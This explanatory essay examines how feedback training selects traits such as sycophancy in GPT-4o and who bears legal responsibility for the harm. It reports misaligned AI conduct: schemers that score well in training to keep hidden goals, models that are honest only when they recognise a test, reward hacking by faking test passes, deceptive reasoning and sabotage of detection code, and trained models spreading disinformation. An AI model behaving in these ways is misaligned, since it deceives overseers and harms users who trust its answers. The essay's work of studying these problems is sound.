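Feedback training can reward several properties of an answer at once, so the same rewards may fit more than one prediction about what a model will do next. The frog example involves a similar problem, because the small, dark, moving things in the frog's past were usually also food. This matters in practice because a developer such as OpenAI would like to know, before releasing a model, how it will treat users and requests that never came up in training.

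### Selection of and selection for

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to distinguish selection *of* from selection *for*, which people often confuse. The toy is a closed tube of balls in several sizes, divided into levels by partitions whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls reach the lowest level. The smallest balls are all green, and the larger ones are all other colors. Sober says there is selection *of* green balls, because they end up at the bottom, but selection *for* smallness, because their size gets them through the holes.

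The same thing happens in breeding. Soubki and colleagues recount that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in 1959, choosing them only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Selection for tameness had led to selection of floppy ears as well. Soubki and colleagues call a trait that spreads this way, without the reward targeting it, a hitchhiker.

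To find out which property selection favored, one has to separate the properties. In Sober's toy, that would mean painting a large ball green and shaking the tube again. The biologist Malte Andersson did something similar in 1982 with long-tailed widowbirds, whose males have tail feathers about half a metre long. He trimmed some males' tails, glued the feathers onto other males, and found that the males with lengthened tails mated more successfully. Gluing feathers onto a male doesn't make him healthier or stronger, so the result suggests that females were selecting for the long tail itself, although Soubki and colleagues present it as a trait that merely accompanies fitness.

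In GPT-4o's training, answers that agreed with the user were probably also warmer and more confident than other answers, and more likely to win approval. A model could have learned to produce any of these properties. The differences would show only in situations where the properties come apart:

| What the model learned | A user writes, "I'm sure my business plan will fail" | A user gives a wrong date and asks for a one-word reply |
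|---|---|---|
| To agree | It agrees that the plan will fail | It confirms the date |
| To be warm | It encourages the user | The habit makes little difference, because one word leaves no room for warmth |
| To sound confident | It gives a firm verdict, good or bad | It answers without hedging, rightly or wrongly |
| To win approval | It offers whatever this user seems to want, probably reassurance | It confirms the date if the user seems to want that |

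Knowing what the reward favored isn't enough to tell which row is right. Training changes the network, whereas shaking the toy leaves the balls as they were, and the tendency the network acquires may not match the property that earned the reward. In the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues, for example, some models rewarded only for correct answers learned to follow wrong hints.

A trait's correlation with the reward can help predict whether training will make the trait more or less common. Soubki and colleagues simulated a simple learner with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward, and some answers also had a trait that didn't affect the reward. The researchers varied the correlation between the trait and quality but kept the reward the same. The trait became more common when it was correlated with high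 quality and rarer when it was correlated with low quality.

They then tested this on a real model with two billion parameters, trained on arithmetic word problems. Before training, they chose 15 internal features: the five whose activity correlated most positively with reward, the five that correlated most negatively, and five with almost no correlation. Over 20 updates, the first group generally became more active and the second less active, while the third stayed near its starting level. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that. The initial correlation therefore predicted the direction of change, but not its size or how long it would last.

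A developer could use the same method to forecast flattery by measuring, before training, how strongly praise, agreement and length each correlate with the reward. The forecast would hold only for prompts like those in training. Similarly, if someone refills Sober's toy with green balls of every size, color no longer predicts which balls will reach the bottom.

### The behavioral selection model

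Knowing what produces a model's behavior helps predict how it will behave on unfamiliar prompts. The behavioral selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris proposed in late 2025, applies selection to a network's internal workings as well as to its answers. Its basic unit is the *cognitive pattern*, any computation in the network that affects the network's behavior. One pattern might make the network praise any plan a user describes, and otherwise be inactive. A pattern has more influence the more the network's behavior would change without it. Training changes this influence by rewarding or penalizing the behavior the pattern causes.

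Some patterns are *motivations*, which favor actions predicted to lead to a particular result. The term includes even a tendency to put a closing bracket after every opening bracket, and it does not imply that the network contains anything like a human wish.

The next step is to draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For GPT-4o, a simple version would be:

reply → ratings and other scores → total reward → the pattern's influence in the released model → effects on the world

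One can estimate how strongly training will select a pattern by working out which replies the pattern would produce during training, then tracing how much those replies would increase its own influence.

Training can strengthen a motivation that doesn't aim at the reward itself. Suppose a network tries to increase the reward figure recorded in a log file. If it can only do so by giving answers that score well, this motivation will earn real reward and gain influence. If the network can edit the file, the recorded figure will go up but the reward used in training won't, and the motivation will gain no influence. How much training strengthens a motivation can therefore depend on the network's abilities, which may change from one version to the next.

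Three very different kinds of motivation can earn the maximum reward in this simple graph.

A *reward-seeker* is a model that aims for the reward itself. Reward-seekers are one kind of *fitness-seeker*, a model that aims either for influence after release or for something that closely causes that influence. If GPT-4o had been a reward-seeker, it would have flattered people because it predicted that flattery would score well.

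A *schemer* is an AI with a goal that it could advance by having influence after release. The standard example is an AI that wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. It earns high scores in training so that it can keep this goal and act on it later. Such an AI would flatter raters in order to gain influence.

The third kind, called a *kludge* in the theory, is a mixture of narrow drives. The model has one drive to praise business plans, another to agree with political opinions, and a third to apologize when a user objects. None of these drives involves any idea of a reward, but a model with a suitable drive for every kind of prompt in training can earn as much reward as a reward-seeker.

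Training responds only to the replies, so it doesn't favor any of the three if they all produce the same replies. They could still behave very differently later. Suppose the developer openly makes a genuine offer of high reward for a harmful act. A reward-seeker would accept, even if this led the developer to retrain it before release. A schemer would have a reason to refuse, because accepting might prevent it from having influence after release. A mixture's response would depend on whether any of its drives happened to apply.

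The motivation developers usually want, to be honest and helpful, may earn less reward than any of these. If a reward model scores flattery above correction on some prompts, as Shapira and colleagues found, an honest model loses reward there. The desired motivation could still survive training largely intact, because developers stop training long before the reward reaches its maximum and many models never try the tricks that would have earned them more.

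### Why priors then decide

When several motivations earn the same reward, which one a model ends up with depends on how likely each was to develop in the first place. In the theory, these starting likelihoods are called *priors*, by analogy with Bayesian reasoning, where evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well doesn't change their relative odds. If a habit of agreeing was nine times as likely as reward-seeking before feedback training, and both earn the same reward, the habit should still be about nine times as likely afterwards.

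Arguments about priors conflict. A single general aim may take fewer parameters to represent than hundreds of separate drives, which favors reward-seekers and schemers. There are many more ways to be a schemer than a reward-seeker, because almost any long-term goal could make an AI scheme. Speed favors habits, because a network that agrees out of habit doesn't have to work out what a grader would like. A schemer that only needs to earn reward during training may gradually lose the rest of its reasoning and become a reward-seeker. Pretraining makes some kinds of character much easier for the network to produce than others.

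Nobody has a common scale for weighing these arguments, so the theory provides a list of candidates without probabilities. For flattery in ordinary conversation, the mixture of narrow drives seems the most likely candidate. Pretraining data contains many examples of praise and agreement to start from, a chatbot can flatter people without reasoning about graders, and researchers have found separate mechanisms for praise, agreement and giving in to an objection.

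Prediction is harder when developers test models before releasing them, because testing adds another round of selection. If they reject every model that flatters people in a test, they may get an honest model, or one that is honest only when it recognizes the test. The order of events in training may also complicate prediction. A model that earns a penalty the first few times it tries a trick may never try it again, even if a subtler version would have earned more reward. Its final behavior would then depend on early accidents that a diagram of one typical episode leaves out. The arithmetic runs suggest that this can happen, since they differed only in their random draws but ended with different habits.

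### How varied training can favor general strategies

A strategy that works on many kinds of task has an advantage that narrow habits lack, because every task in training can strengthen it. *Physics of RL* makes this argument precise with a toy model. Suppose that a share p of an AI's attempts at a task involve reasoning about how to get the reward, and that these earn s on average. The other attempts use skills specific to the task and earn l on average. The expected reward is then

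p × s + (1 − p) × l

If training follows the slope of this expression, it raises the log-odds of reward-seeking in proportion to p(1 − p)(s − l). When reward-seeking is rare, this increase is tiny even if the strategy gets high reward. Meanwhile, the AI gets better at the task by ordinary means, which may close the gap between s and l before reward-seeking spreads.

Suppose p is 0.001, s is 0.8 and l is 0.5 (these figures are invented). The push towards reward-seeking is then about 0.0003. If local skill also follows an S-shaped curve, as it does in the toy model, the push to improve it is (1 − p) × l × (1 − l), or about 0.25. That is more than 800 times as strong, so training on a single kind of task improves local skill much faster than it increases reward-seeking.

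If the same amount of training is divided among 1,000 kinds of task and local skills don't carry over between them at all, each local skill gets a thousandth of the training, so the push on it falls to about 0.00025. If reward-seeking carries over fully, it still benefits from all of the training, so the push on it stays at about 0.0003, now slightly stronger than the push on each local skill. In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more kinds of task it took for reward-seeking to win.

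*Physics of RL* therefore hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework published in December 2026 by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research and elsewhere, could help test such arguments because it quantifies the training pressures behind a trait.

The hypothesis assumes that reward-seeking increases reward in most environments and that learning it in one environment makes it more likely in others. Readers of *Physics of RL* questioned both assumptions. One suggested that reward-seeking might depend on task-specific skill, since knowing what a grader rewards is of little use to an AI that can't do the task. Another pointed out that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, probably carries over well between tasks too. Varied training may therefore favor general abilities, including some that developers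 want.

By this argument, training would probably favor flattery as a general tendency to agree, rather than as hundreds of separate habits for business plans, poems and quarrels, provided it rewards agreement in all of these areas. If training rewarded agreement in conversation but penalized it in mathematics, a general tendency would do worse, and training would be more likely to favor a strategy that took account of who was judging. So a developer who added many tasks that penalize agreement might get a more honest model, or one that is better at telling when flattery will be welcome.

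The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 increasingly sided with its grader as training went on. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported an attempt to repeat their experiment on Olmo 3, using its published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but the effect did not appear. Olmo 3's training may not have been varied enough to produce it, but that explanation is easy to give after seeing the result. Testing it would require training copies of one model on different numbers of environments, keeping the total amount of training the same, and checking whether reward-seeking appeared where the theory predicted.

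### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou tested a prediction about behavior closer to flattery. If exaggerated or false messages tend to win more approval from an audience, training a model to win approval should make it exaggerate and deceive more, even though nobody asked for that. El and Zou had language models compete in three simulated settings by writing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Other language models played the customers, voters and readers. El and Zou then trained the competing models on what the audience had preferred.

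The trained models did better with the audience, and more of their text was misleading or harmful:

| Setting | Gain with the audience | Change in unwanted behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

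This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful, so prompt instructions may be a weak defense against a trait that training rewards. OpenAI used this defense when it tried to fix GPT-4o by changing its system prompt.

The large percentages are relative increases. If 1 percent of posts contained disinformation before training, a rise of 188.6 percent would bring the figure to about 2.9 percent. That would matter on a platform with millions of posts, but most posts would still contain no disinformation.

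The results also show selection *of* deception without establishing selection *for* it. The audience may have preferred false claims, or vivid and specific writing, which is easier to produce by making things up. Researchers could test this by showing the audience pairs of equally vivid messages, one true and one false, much as Andersson added tail feathers to otherwise ordinary birds. If the audience preferred neither, rewarding vividness and checking facts separately might remove most of the deception without losing the audience.

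A selection explanation predicted the direction of these changes but not their size. The general theory doesn't explain why disinformation rose so much more in social media than in sales. To predict that, El and Zou would have needed to measure before training how strongly each unwanted behavior correlated with approval, as Soubki and colleagues did for internal features.

### The same reward can teach different traits

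In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment that tests how much we can infer about a trait from the rewarded behavior that produced it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its developer grades the task. For example, the model can write a program that exits early with a code that makes the grader record every test as passed.

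The researchers gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that Anthropic knew were vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also misbehaved in ways the training never rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, its private reasoning was deceptive in about half of its answers, with the model pretending to be aligned to hide other aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

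Ordinary safety training on chatbot-style conversations made the model behave well in conversations but not in many agentic tasks. This is what one would expect if the model had a mixture of drives that were active in different contexts. A developer who tested only conversations would have misjudged how the model would behave elsewhere.

In some runs of the study, the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique they call *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases and earned reward for it, but its misbehavior on other tests fell by 75 to 90 percent.

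The researchers' explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to associate cheating with being a bad character generally. If a model cheats when it isn't supposed to, each reward strengthens whatever in the network produces rule-breaking, and this may affect its behavior elsewhere. If the prompt permits cheating, the same act is compatible with following instructions. In terms of Sober's toy, the prompt changes which colors go with which sizes but leaves the holes the same. An observer who had a complete list of the model's actions and rewards, but not its prompts, could not have predicted the difference.

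A similar experiment on flattery would train two copies of a model on the same flattering answers, with the same scores. The training prompts would instruct one copy to be frank with users and tell the other that the user had asked for encouragement. If flattery works like reward hacking, the first copy should be more likely to flatter people who want an honest opinion, and may also get worse at following other instructions. The second should flatter mainly on request. Inoculation would not remove the ability to flatter, though, so a developer would have to check that users' ordinary requests for support didn't trigger flattery.

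Good behavior can spread as well. OpenAI mixed a small amount of data rewarding beneficial traits into a broader training run and found that the model became more truthful, more transparent and more open to correction. It also did better on dozens of other tests, including some for deception and harmful advice, even when the beneficial data came from a single domain. It was also harder to steer towards harm. A developer can't predict a model's new behavior just by listing the good or bad behavior it was rewarded for, because the prompts and the model's associations from pretraining also affect what it learns.

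### An untested prediction about who gives the feedback

The author-coupling conjecture is that feedback from the people who wrote the prompts will make a model more sycophantic than feedback from independent raters. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from users rating answers to their own prompts, but developers also pay people to compare answers to prompts that others wrote. If the conjecture is right, developers should treat these as different kinds of data, even if both go into the reward as human preferences.

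There are good reasons to expect prompt authors to favor agreeable answers more than independent raters do. An author who has just defended a business plan has something to lose from criticism, while an independent rater doesn't. Authors are also more likely to believe the claims in their own prompts, so they may pick an agreeing answer because they think it is true. But the difference could go the other way, because an author who needs working code or sound medical advice has more reason than a stranger to want the truth, and a paid rater may favor agreeable answers because they look polite.

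An experiment could separate these possibilities:

1. Ask several hundred people to write prompts about their own beliefs, plans and disagreements. Include factual topics on which some of them will be wrong.
2. For each prompt, produce one answer that endorses the author's view and one that challenges it, matched for length, warmth and confidence.
3. Have three groups choose between the same pairs: the authors, independent raters who share the author's view, and independent raters who don't.
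4. Train a separate reward model on each group's choices. Use each one to train several copies of the same starting model, with identical settings apart from the random draws.
5. Test all the copies on new prompts, each in a neutral version and a version that states the user's opinion, and have graders who don't know how each copy was trained measure how far the answers shift.

Comparing authors with independent raters who share their views would show whether being the one flattered matters. Comparing those raters with independent raters who do not share the views would show how much of the effect comes from the shared belief. Without the raters who share the authors' views, researchers could mistake a shared error for a preference for flattery.

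A modest difference between raters could have a large effect on the models. Suppose authors choose the endorsing answer 58 percent of the time and independent raters choose it 52 percent of the time. The starting model agrees with mistaken users 20 percent of the time, and training is at β = 5, as in the earlier examples. By the same formula, the model trained on authors' choices would agree about 56 percent of the time, and the model trained on independent raters' choices about 27 percent.

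The first stage of the experiment would be fairly cheap. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 58 and 52 percent at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 1,100 independent comparisons from each group. They would need more in practice, because several choices by one person provide less information than the same number by different people. If the groups' choices didn't differ, there would be little reason to pay for the training runs. If the choices differed but the trained models didn't, the conjecture would have failed at the second step, and the formula would have overestimated how strongly training amplifies a preference.

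### Stories fitted afterwards

Almost any result of this experiment would be easy to explain afterward. If authors' feedback produced more flattery, we could say that people like praise, and if it produced less, that people who need help want the truth. Biologists have long argued about such explanations. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused many colleagues of dividing organisms into traits, inventing a use for each one, and inventing another whenever the first turned out to be wrong.

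Gould and Lewontin's main example came from a cathedral in Venice, San Marco. Where a dome rests on rounded arches, the arches leave tapering triangular spaces between them, which Gould and Lewontin called spandrels. These spaces are a by-product of putting a dome on arches, but artists filled them with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made for the mosaics. Some of a model's habits may be spandrels too. Training that rewards enthusiasm may also produce exclamation marks, even if no rater has ever cared about them. There would then be no need to explain the habit by asking why users like exclamation marks.

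How a researcher divides behavior into traits can also affect the answer. In *Adaptationism and Trait Individuation*, DiFrisco and Ramsey (2023) argue that whether most traits are adaptations, meaning roughly that natural selection produced them for what they do, can depend on how one counts traits. If biologists pick out traits by what selection has acted on, the claim that most traits are adaptations may be true only because they assumed it from the start. Researchers would make the same mistake if they defined sycophancy as whatever agreeable behavior the reward had increased, then concluded that reward explains sycophancy. Before looking at the reward scores, they need to define sycophancy by what the model does.

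This criticism doesn't show that selection explanations are usually wrong. Biologists can test a selection explanation for a widowbird's tail, and developers are in a better position because they can repeat a training run with one thing changed. But a test provides much weaker evidence if researchers can choose the prediction after seeing the result.

To commit to a prediction, researchers should publish it with a date before training begins, along with the starting model, training data, test prompts and grading method. They should also pick one main measure, because testing ten independent measures at the 5 percent level gives about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one significant difference even when there are no real differences.

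For the author-coupling experiment, researchers might commit to the prediction that models trained on authors' choices will agree with mistaken users at least 10 percentage points more often than models trained on the choices of independent raters who share the authors' views. They would average the results over five runs per group and 500 new prompts. A difference below 3 points would count as a failure, and one between 3 and 10 points would support a weaker effect than predicted. The researchers should also record what rival explanations predict. For example, if raters reward warmth rather than agreement, answers matched for warmth should produce little difference between the groups, and a large difference would count against that explanation.

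## Deciding who is responsible

We often blame people for harm they didn't intend, such as a driver who looks at a phone and hits a cyclist. So someone could be to blame for any harm GPT-4o did by flattering people, even if nobody at OpenAI wanted the flattery and neither the users who rated its answers nor the model itself planned it. Otherwise, companies could disown any bad habit that a model picked up in training. It is harder to decide whether anyone involved in GPT-4o's training and release was careless in the way the driver was.

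### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias gave the best-known version of this worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Traditionally, we hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias thought this was fair only if they could predict and control its behavior. The maker of a machine that learns may be unable to do so even in principle, he argued, and in that case doesn't deserve the blame. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

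GPT-4o fits this argument less well than one might expect. Matthias was especially concerned with machines that keep learning while people use them, but GPT-4o's weights stayed the same between updates, so OpenAI could test the finished version as often as it liked before releasing it. OpenAI couldn't have predicted every reply, but a few hundred test prompts could have shown whether the new version flattered people much more than the old one.

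*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts the philosophers who have replied to Matthias into those who doubt that such gaps exist, those who accept them but aren't worried, and those who are worried, some of whom think we can fill the gaps. Daniel Tigard, one of the doubters, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility is a flexible process with several forms, so when one form doesn't fit a case, another may. Even if an engineer doesn't deserve blame for a flattering model, we can still demand an explanation from the engineer and insist on a repair.

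*Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* challenges the pessimists to say more precisely when a gap occurs and why it would be bad. The first challenge applies well to flattery. A gap exists only if nobody could reasonably have prevented the harm, and the fact that the model learned its behavior doesn't establish that alone.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject both the view that the problem is intractable and the view that it is imaginary. They also reject the idea that a new technical or legal tool could solve it alone. They distinguish four gaps, and GPT-4o gives an example of each:

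- **Culpability.** Perhaps nobody deserves blame, because nobody could have known what the training would do.
- **Moral accountability.** The people who built the system may be unable to explain its behavior to those it affected. OpenAI could say only that several changes might have contributed to the flattery.
- **Public accountability.** Citizens may be unable to get an explanation from the institutions that have power over them. Outsiders still don't know what weight OpenAI gave the thumbs signal.
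- **Active responsibility.** The people in a position to prevent harm may not know that it is their job, or may lack the means or the motive. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its checks before release.

Keeping these apart helps because closing one can leave the others open. A court could order OpenAI to pay damages without anyone learning why the model flattered people. OpenAI could also publish a full explanation that showed nobody had been careless.

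In a paper on medical AI whose workings nobody can inspect, Nyholm, Lang and a colleague propose that the people involved voluntarily take some responsibility for things they are not strictly to blame for. OpenAI did a little of this when it called the release a mistake. But a company can easily accept responsibility in a blog post and then deny it in court, where it may have to pay large damages, so anyone who has been harmed needs a claim that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

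### The company, the raters and the model

A person's or company's responsibility for a selected trait depends on how much they contributed to it, what they knew, how much control they had and whether they could have prevented it.

OpenAI contributed at almost every step, from choosing the example answers to releasing HH, and it had general warnings about flattery. It had nearly complete control before the release, since it could have reduced the weight on the thumbs signal, delayed the update or kept the existing version. Its responsibility doesn't depend on feedback being the main cause. If the flattery came from example answers that other models had written, OpenAI still chose to train on them, though the developer of those models may share the responsibility.

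The name "OpenAI" also covers many people. One engineer may have added the signal, others may have noticed that the model seemed off, and a manager may have compared the usage figures. Each could say that the outcome depended on somebody else. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that complex technology makes the problem worse, because it is harder to work out afterward who was responsible for what.

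In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Philip Pettit argues that we should hold a company itself responsible when it is organized well enough to make judgments and act on them. Otherwise, people could arrange their work so that the group did harm for which no member was to blame. Pettit discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts convicted nobody. OpenAI easily meets Pettit's condition, because it weighed the testers' doubts against the user data and made a decision as a company.

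The users who pressed thumbs-up also contributed, but each only very slightly. In the earlier example, raters prefer the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time, and training at β = 5 raises agreement with mistaken users from 20 to 41 percent. Suppose the reward model learned from a million comparisons. If one rater had chosen the agreeing answer instead of the correction, agreement would have risen by about 0.0005 of a percentage point, or five more flattering replies in every million sent to mistaken users. Nobody would notice this difference, although a billion replies to such users would include about 5,000 more flattering ones.

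The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a similar case in 1984. A thousand torturers each press a button that increases every victim's pain by an imperceptible amount. Parfit concluded that each torturer acts wrongly because each knows that together they inflict great pain. ChatGPT's users had no such knowledge. They couldn't see the other ratings or the weight OpenAI gave them, and they had no say in how the company used them. Users who gave a pleasant reply a thumbs-up were also using the button as intended.

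Paid raters know more, since they are hired to help train a model and usually follow written instructions. A rater who ignored an instruction to penalize flattery would deserve some criticism. If the instructions never mentioned flattery, whoever wrote them would be mainly at fault.

The model produced the flattering words but had no say in its training. It is unclear whether it aimed at approval, and even if it did, it may not have understood that flattery could hurt someone. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2022) asks whether anger at an AI system makes any more sense than anger at a car that has broken down. One traditional argument against such anger is that punishment can't teach a machine anything. That argument is weaker for a language model, because training can penalize flattering answers and so make them rarer. But the developer decides whether to apply the penalty,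 and the model can't compensate anyone. Blaming the model would therefore mostly distract from the company that can correct it.

### Four standards of fault

The law has several standards of responsibility for harm, which depend to different degrees on the state of mind of the person who caused it. Exact definitions vary between countries and areas of law, but rough ones are enough to show where a selection explanation makes a difference.

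| Standard | What the accuser has to show | Effect of showing that selection produced the flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The developer wanted the result or knew it was practically certain | Can rebut the charge, if nobody wanted or expected flattery |
| Recklessness | The developer knew of a serious, unjustified risk and went ahead | Rebuts nothing if the developer knew what selection might favor |
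| Negligence | A reasonably careful developer would have taken more care | Rebuts nothing, and may identify the missing precaution |
| Strict liability | The product was defective and the defect caused the harm | Rebuts nothing, because fault is not part of the claim |

A developer who says "nobody designed it" rebuts only the charge that they intended the behavior. Even that defense fails if they deliberately selected for the behavior, as some breeders select for traits.

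The public evidence about GPT-4o's release fits negligence better than intention. OpenAI had warnings about flattery but released HH without measuring it. The decision was reckless only if the people who made it recognized a serious risk and disregarded it. That depends on whether they understood the testers' complaint as a warning about flattery, and whether they thought flattery was dangerous or just irritating.

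OpenAI could reply that sycophancy tests, though available in 2025, weren't yet a normal condition for releasing a chatbot. Courts give some weight to an industry's usual practice but don't treat it as conclusive. In 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because neither tug had a working radio that could have received the weather forecast. Such radios were available but few tugs had them, and the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

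### Before and after April 2025

Negligence depends on what a careful developer could have foreseen, so the same mistake can become harder to excuse as knowledge grows. The first people who bred dogs for flat faces may not have known that the dogs would struggle to breathe. Someone who breeds them today can't make that excuse, because veterinarians have since explained the connection.

A chatbot developer's position has changed in much the same way:

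| What a developer could know | Early April 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| That people's approval can favor agreement | Sharma and colleagues had reported it in 2023 | OpenAI has described it happening in its own product |
| How a small preference can grow in training | Researchers had studied the problem, mostly in small models | Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia have published a formula and measured reward gaps |
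| How to test for it | Anthropic had built a test, and OpenAI was working on one | Researchers have published many tests, including some for emotional support |
| What harm it might do | There were warnings and some disturbing emails from users | Families and governments have described deaths and hospitalizations in detail |

By April 2025, OpenAI had already foreseen the general tendency toward flattery. It was harder to foresee that a single update would make the flattery so much worse, or that flattery might contribute to serious injuries. A developer who repeated the mistake now could hardly claim that either was unforeseeable.

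One way to make this more precise comes from Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the tugboat decision. In 1947, Hand suggested that a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, or

B < P × L

Suppose that testing for flattery and delaying a release would cost $2 million and prevent a harm of $100 million. If a careful developer would put the chance of that harm at 1 percent, the expected loss is $1 million and skipping the test is not negligent. If a famous failure then leads careful developers to put the chance at 10 percent, the expected loss rises to $10 million and skipping the test is negligent, even if the model and the test are the same.

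The formula also shows why OpenAI's defense for April 2025 isn't very strong. A simple sycophancy test costs far less than $2 million, and when a precaution is cheap enough, skipping it is negligent even if the probability of harm is small. But a developer can't run every cheap test someone might think of. Nobody would call OpenAI negligent for having no test for goblins, but sycophancy was different because OpenAI had already listed it among the behaviors ChatGPT should avoid.

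Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, which doesn't require predicting each reply or how large an effect training will have. One could predict that a model trained to please might praise bad plans, including dangerous ones, even though nobody could have predicted that it would praise a plan for a soggy cereal cafe.

The parties often disagree about how general the description should be. In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiff says ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented it. This is a reasonable point about one man's plan, but it would be a less convincing reply to the claim that OpenAI should have expected an overly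 agreeable chatbot to encourage some violent users.

### A European rule about effects

The European Union's AI Act bans certain AI systems that use manipulative techniques. Article 5 covers techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior, so the ban can apply even if the developer didn't intend the distortion. It applies only if the system also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

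The article's application to flattery is less certain because, apart from subliminal techniques, it covers techniques that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". A developer could argue that a trait nobody chose has no purpose. The Act's introductory text weakens this argument by explaining that a provider need not have intended to cause significant harm. The European Commission goes further in its guidelines of February 2025, which mention that a system can learn manipulative techniques because they exploit feedback from people. This is essentially a selection explanation, and the Commission uses it to include such systems in the article's scope.

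Most flattery would still fall outside the ban. Praise for a silly business idea doesn't usually cause significant harm, and it doesn't change the decision of a user who was going to open the business anyway. The ban is much more likely to cover praise for stopping medication, if the praise affected what the person did. The ban began to apply in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released HH, and the rules on fines began to apply that August. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

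### The lawsuits against OpenAI

American law has no equivalent rule, so people who say ChatGPT harmed them have relied mostly on older doctrines. The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had become a suicide coach for their 16-year-old son, Adam, and isolated him from his family.

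The Raines' *Complaint* accuses OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, and brings each claim under both strict liability and negligence. For strict liability, they argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal. This test concerns the product, not its maker's state of mind. California courts have a second test, which asks whether a design's risks outweigh its benefits and doesn't depend on anyone's intentions either.

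OpenAI might argue that flattery wasn't part of GPT-4o's design, since it broke the company's own rules for the model. That would be risky, because product law also imposes strict liability for manufacturing defects, where a product doesn't turn out as its maker intended. That category was made for cases like a single cracked bottle, and it fits poorly when every copy of a model is identical. It seems more natural to treat the reward signals and their weights as part of the design, and the flattery as a result of it.

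OpenAI's published defense instead disputes causation. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company calls Adam's death a tragedy that ChatGPT did not cause, and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. According to *Raine v. OpenAI*, an encyclopedia article on the case, the company also argues that he had thought about suicide for years before using ChatGPT, and that he got around its safeguards by pretending to ask about a fictional character.

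Adam died on April 11, 2025, almost two weeks before OpenAI began to release the April update, HH, so it can't have contributed to his death. A claim that flattery contributed must concern an earlier version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong in April doesn't cover. Even a complete explanation of why a version tended to flatter would not show that the tendency caused a particular death. To decide that, a court has to look at the conversations and the rest of the person's life.

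San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), from February 3, coordinated 12 similar lawsuits, including *Raine*, and paused them until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported the coordination, while Matthew Raine opposed it. In a memorandum supporting the request, other plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to foster dependency through features such as persistent memory and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". The court didn't rule on whether the allegation was true.

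The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported on December 1 that the group of lawsuits had grown to 33, now before Judge Ethan Schulman. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect the company from strict product liability, though a negligence claim could still succeed. But a European Union directive that member countries must adopt by December 9, 2026 counts software as a product.

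The plaintiffs' lawyers mostly describe the flattery as intended. Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, about a 17-year-old who died by suicide, says the model "was designed to" respond with affection and flattery. Matthew Bergman, another lawyer in the litigation, called the company's design decisions both "deliberate" and "reckless". A selection explanation counts against "deliberate" much more than against "reckless". According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing how its "sycophantic design" would affect people's mental health. This claim doesn't depend on OpenAI having intended the flattery.

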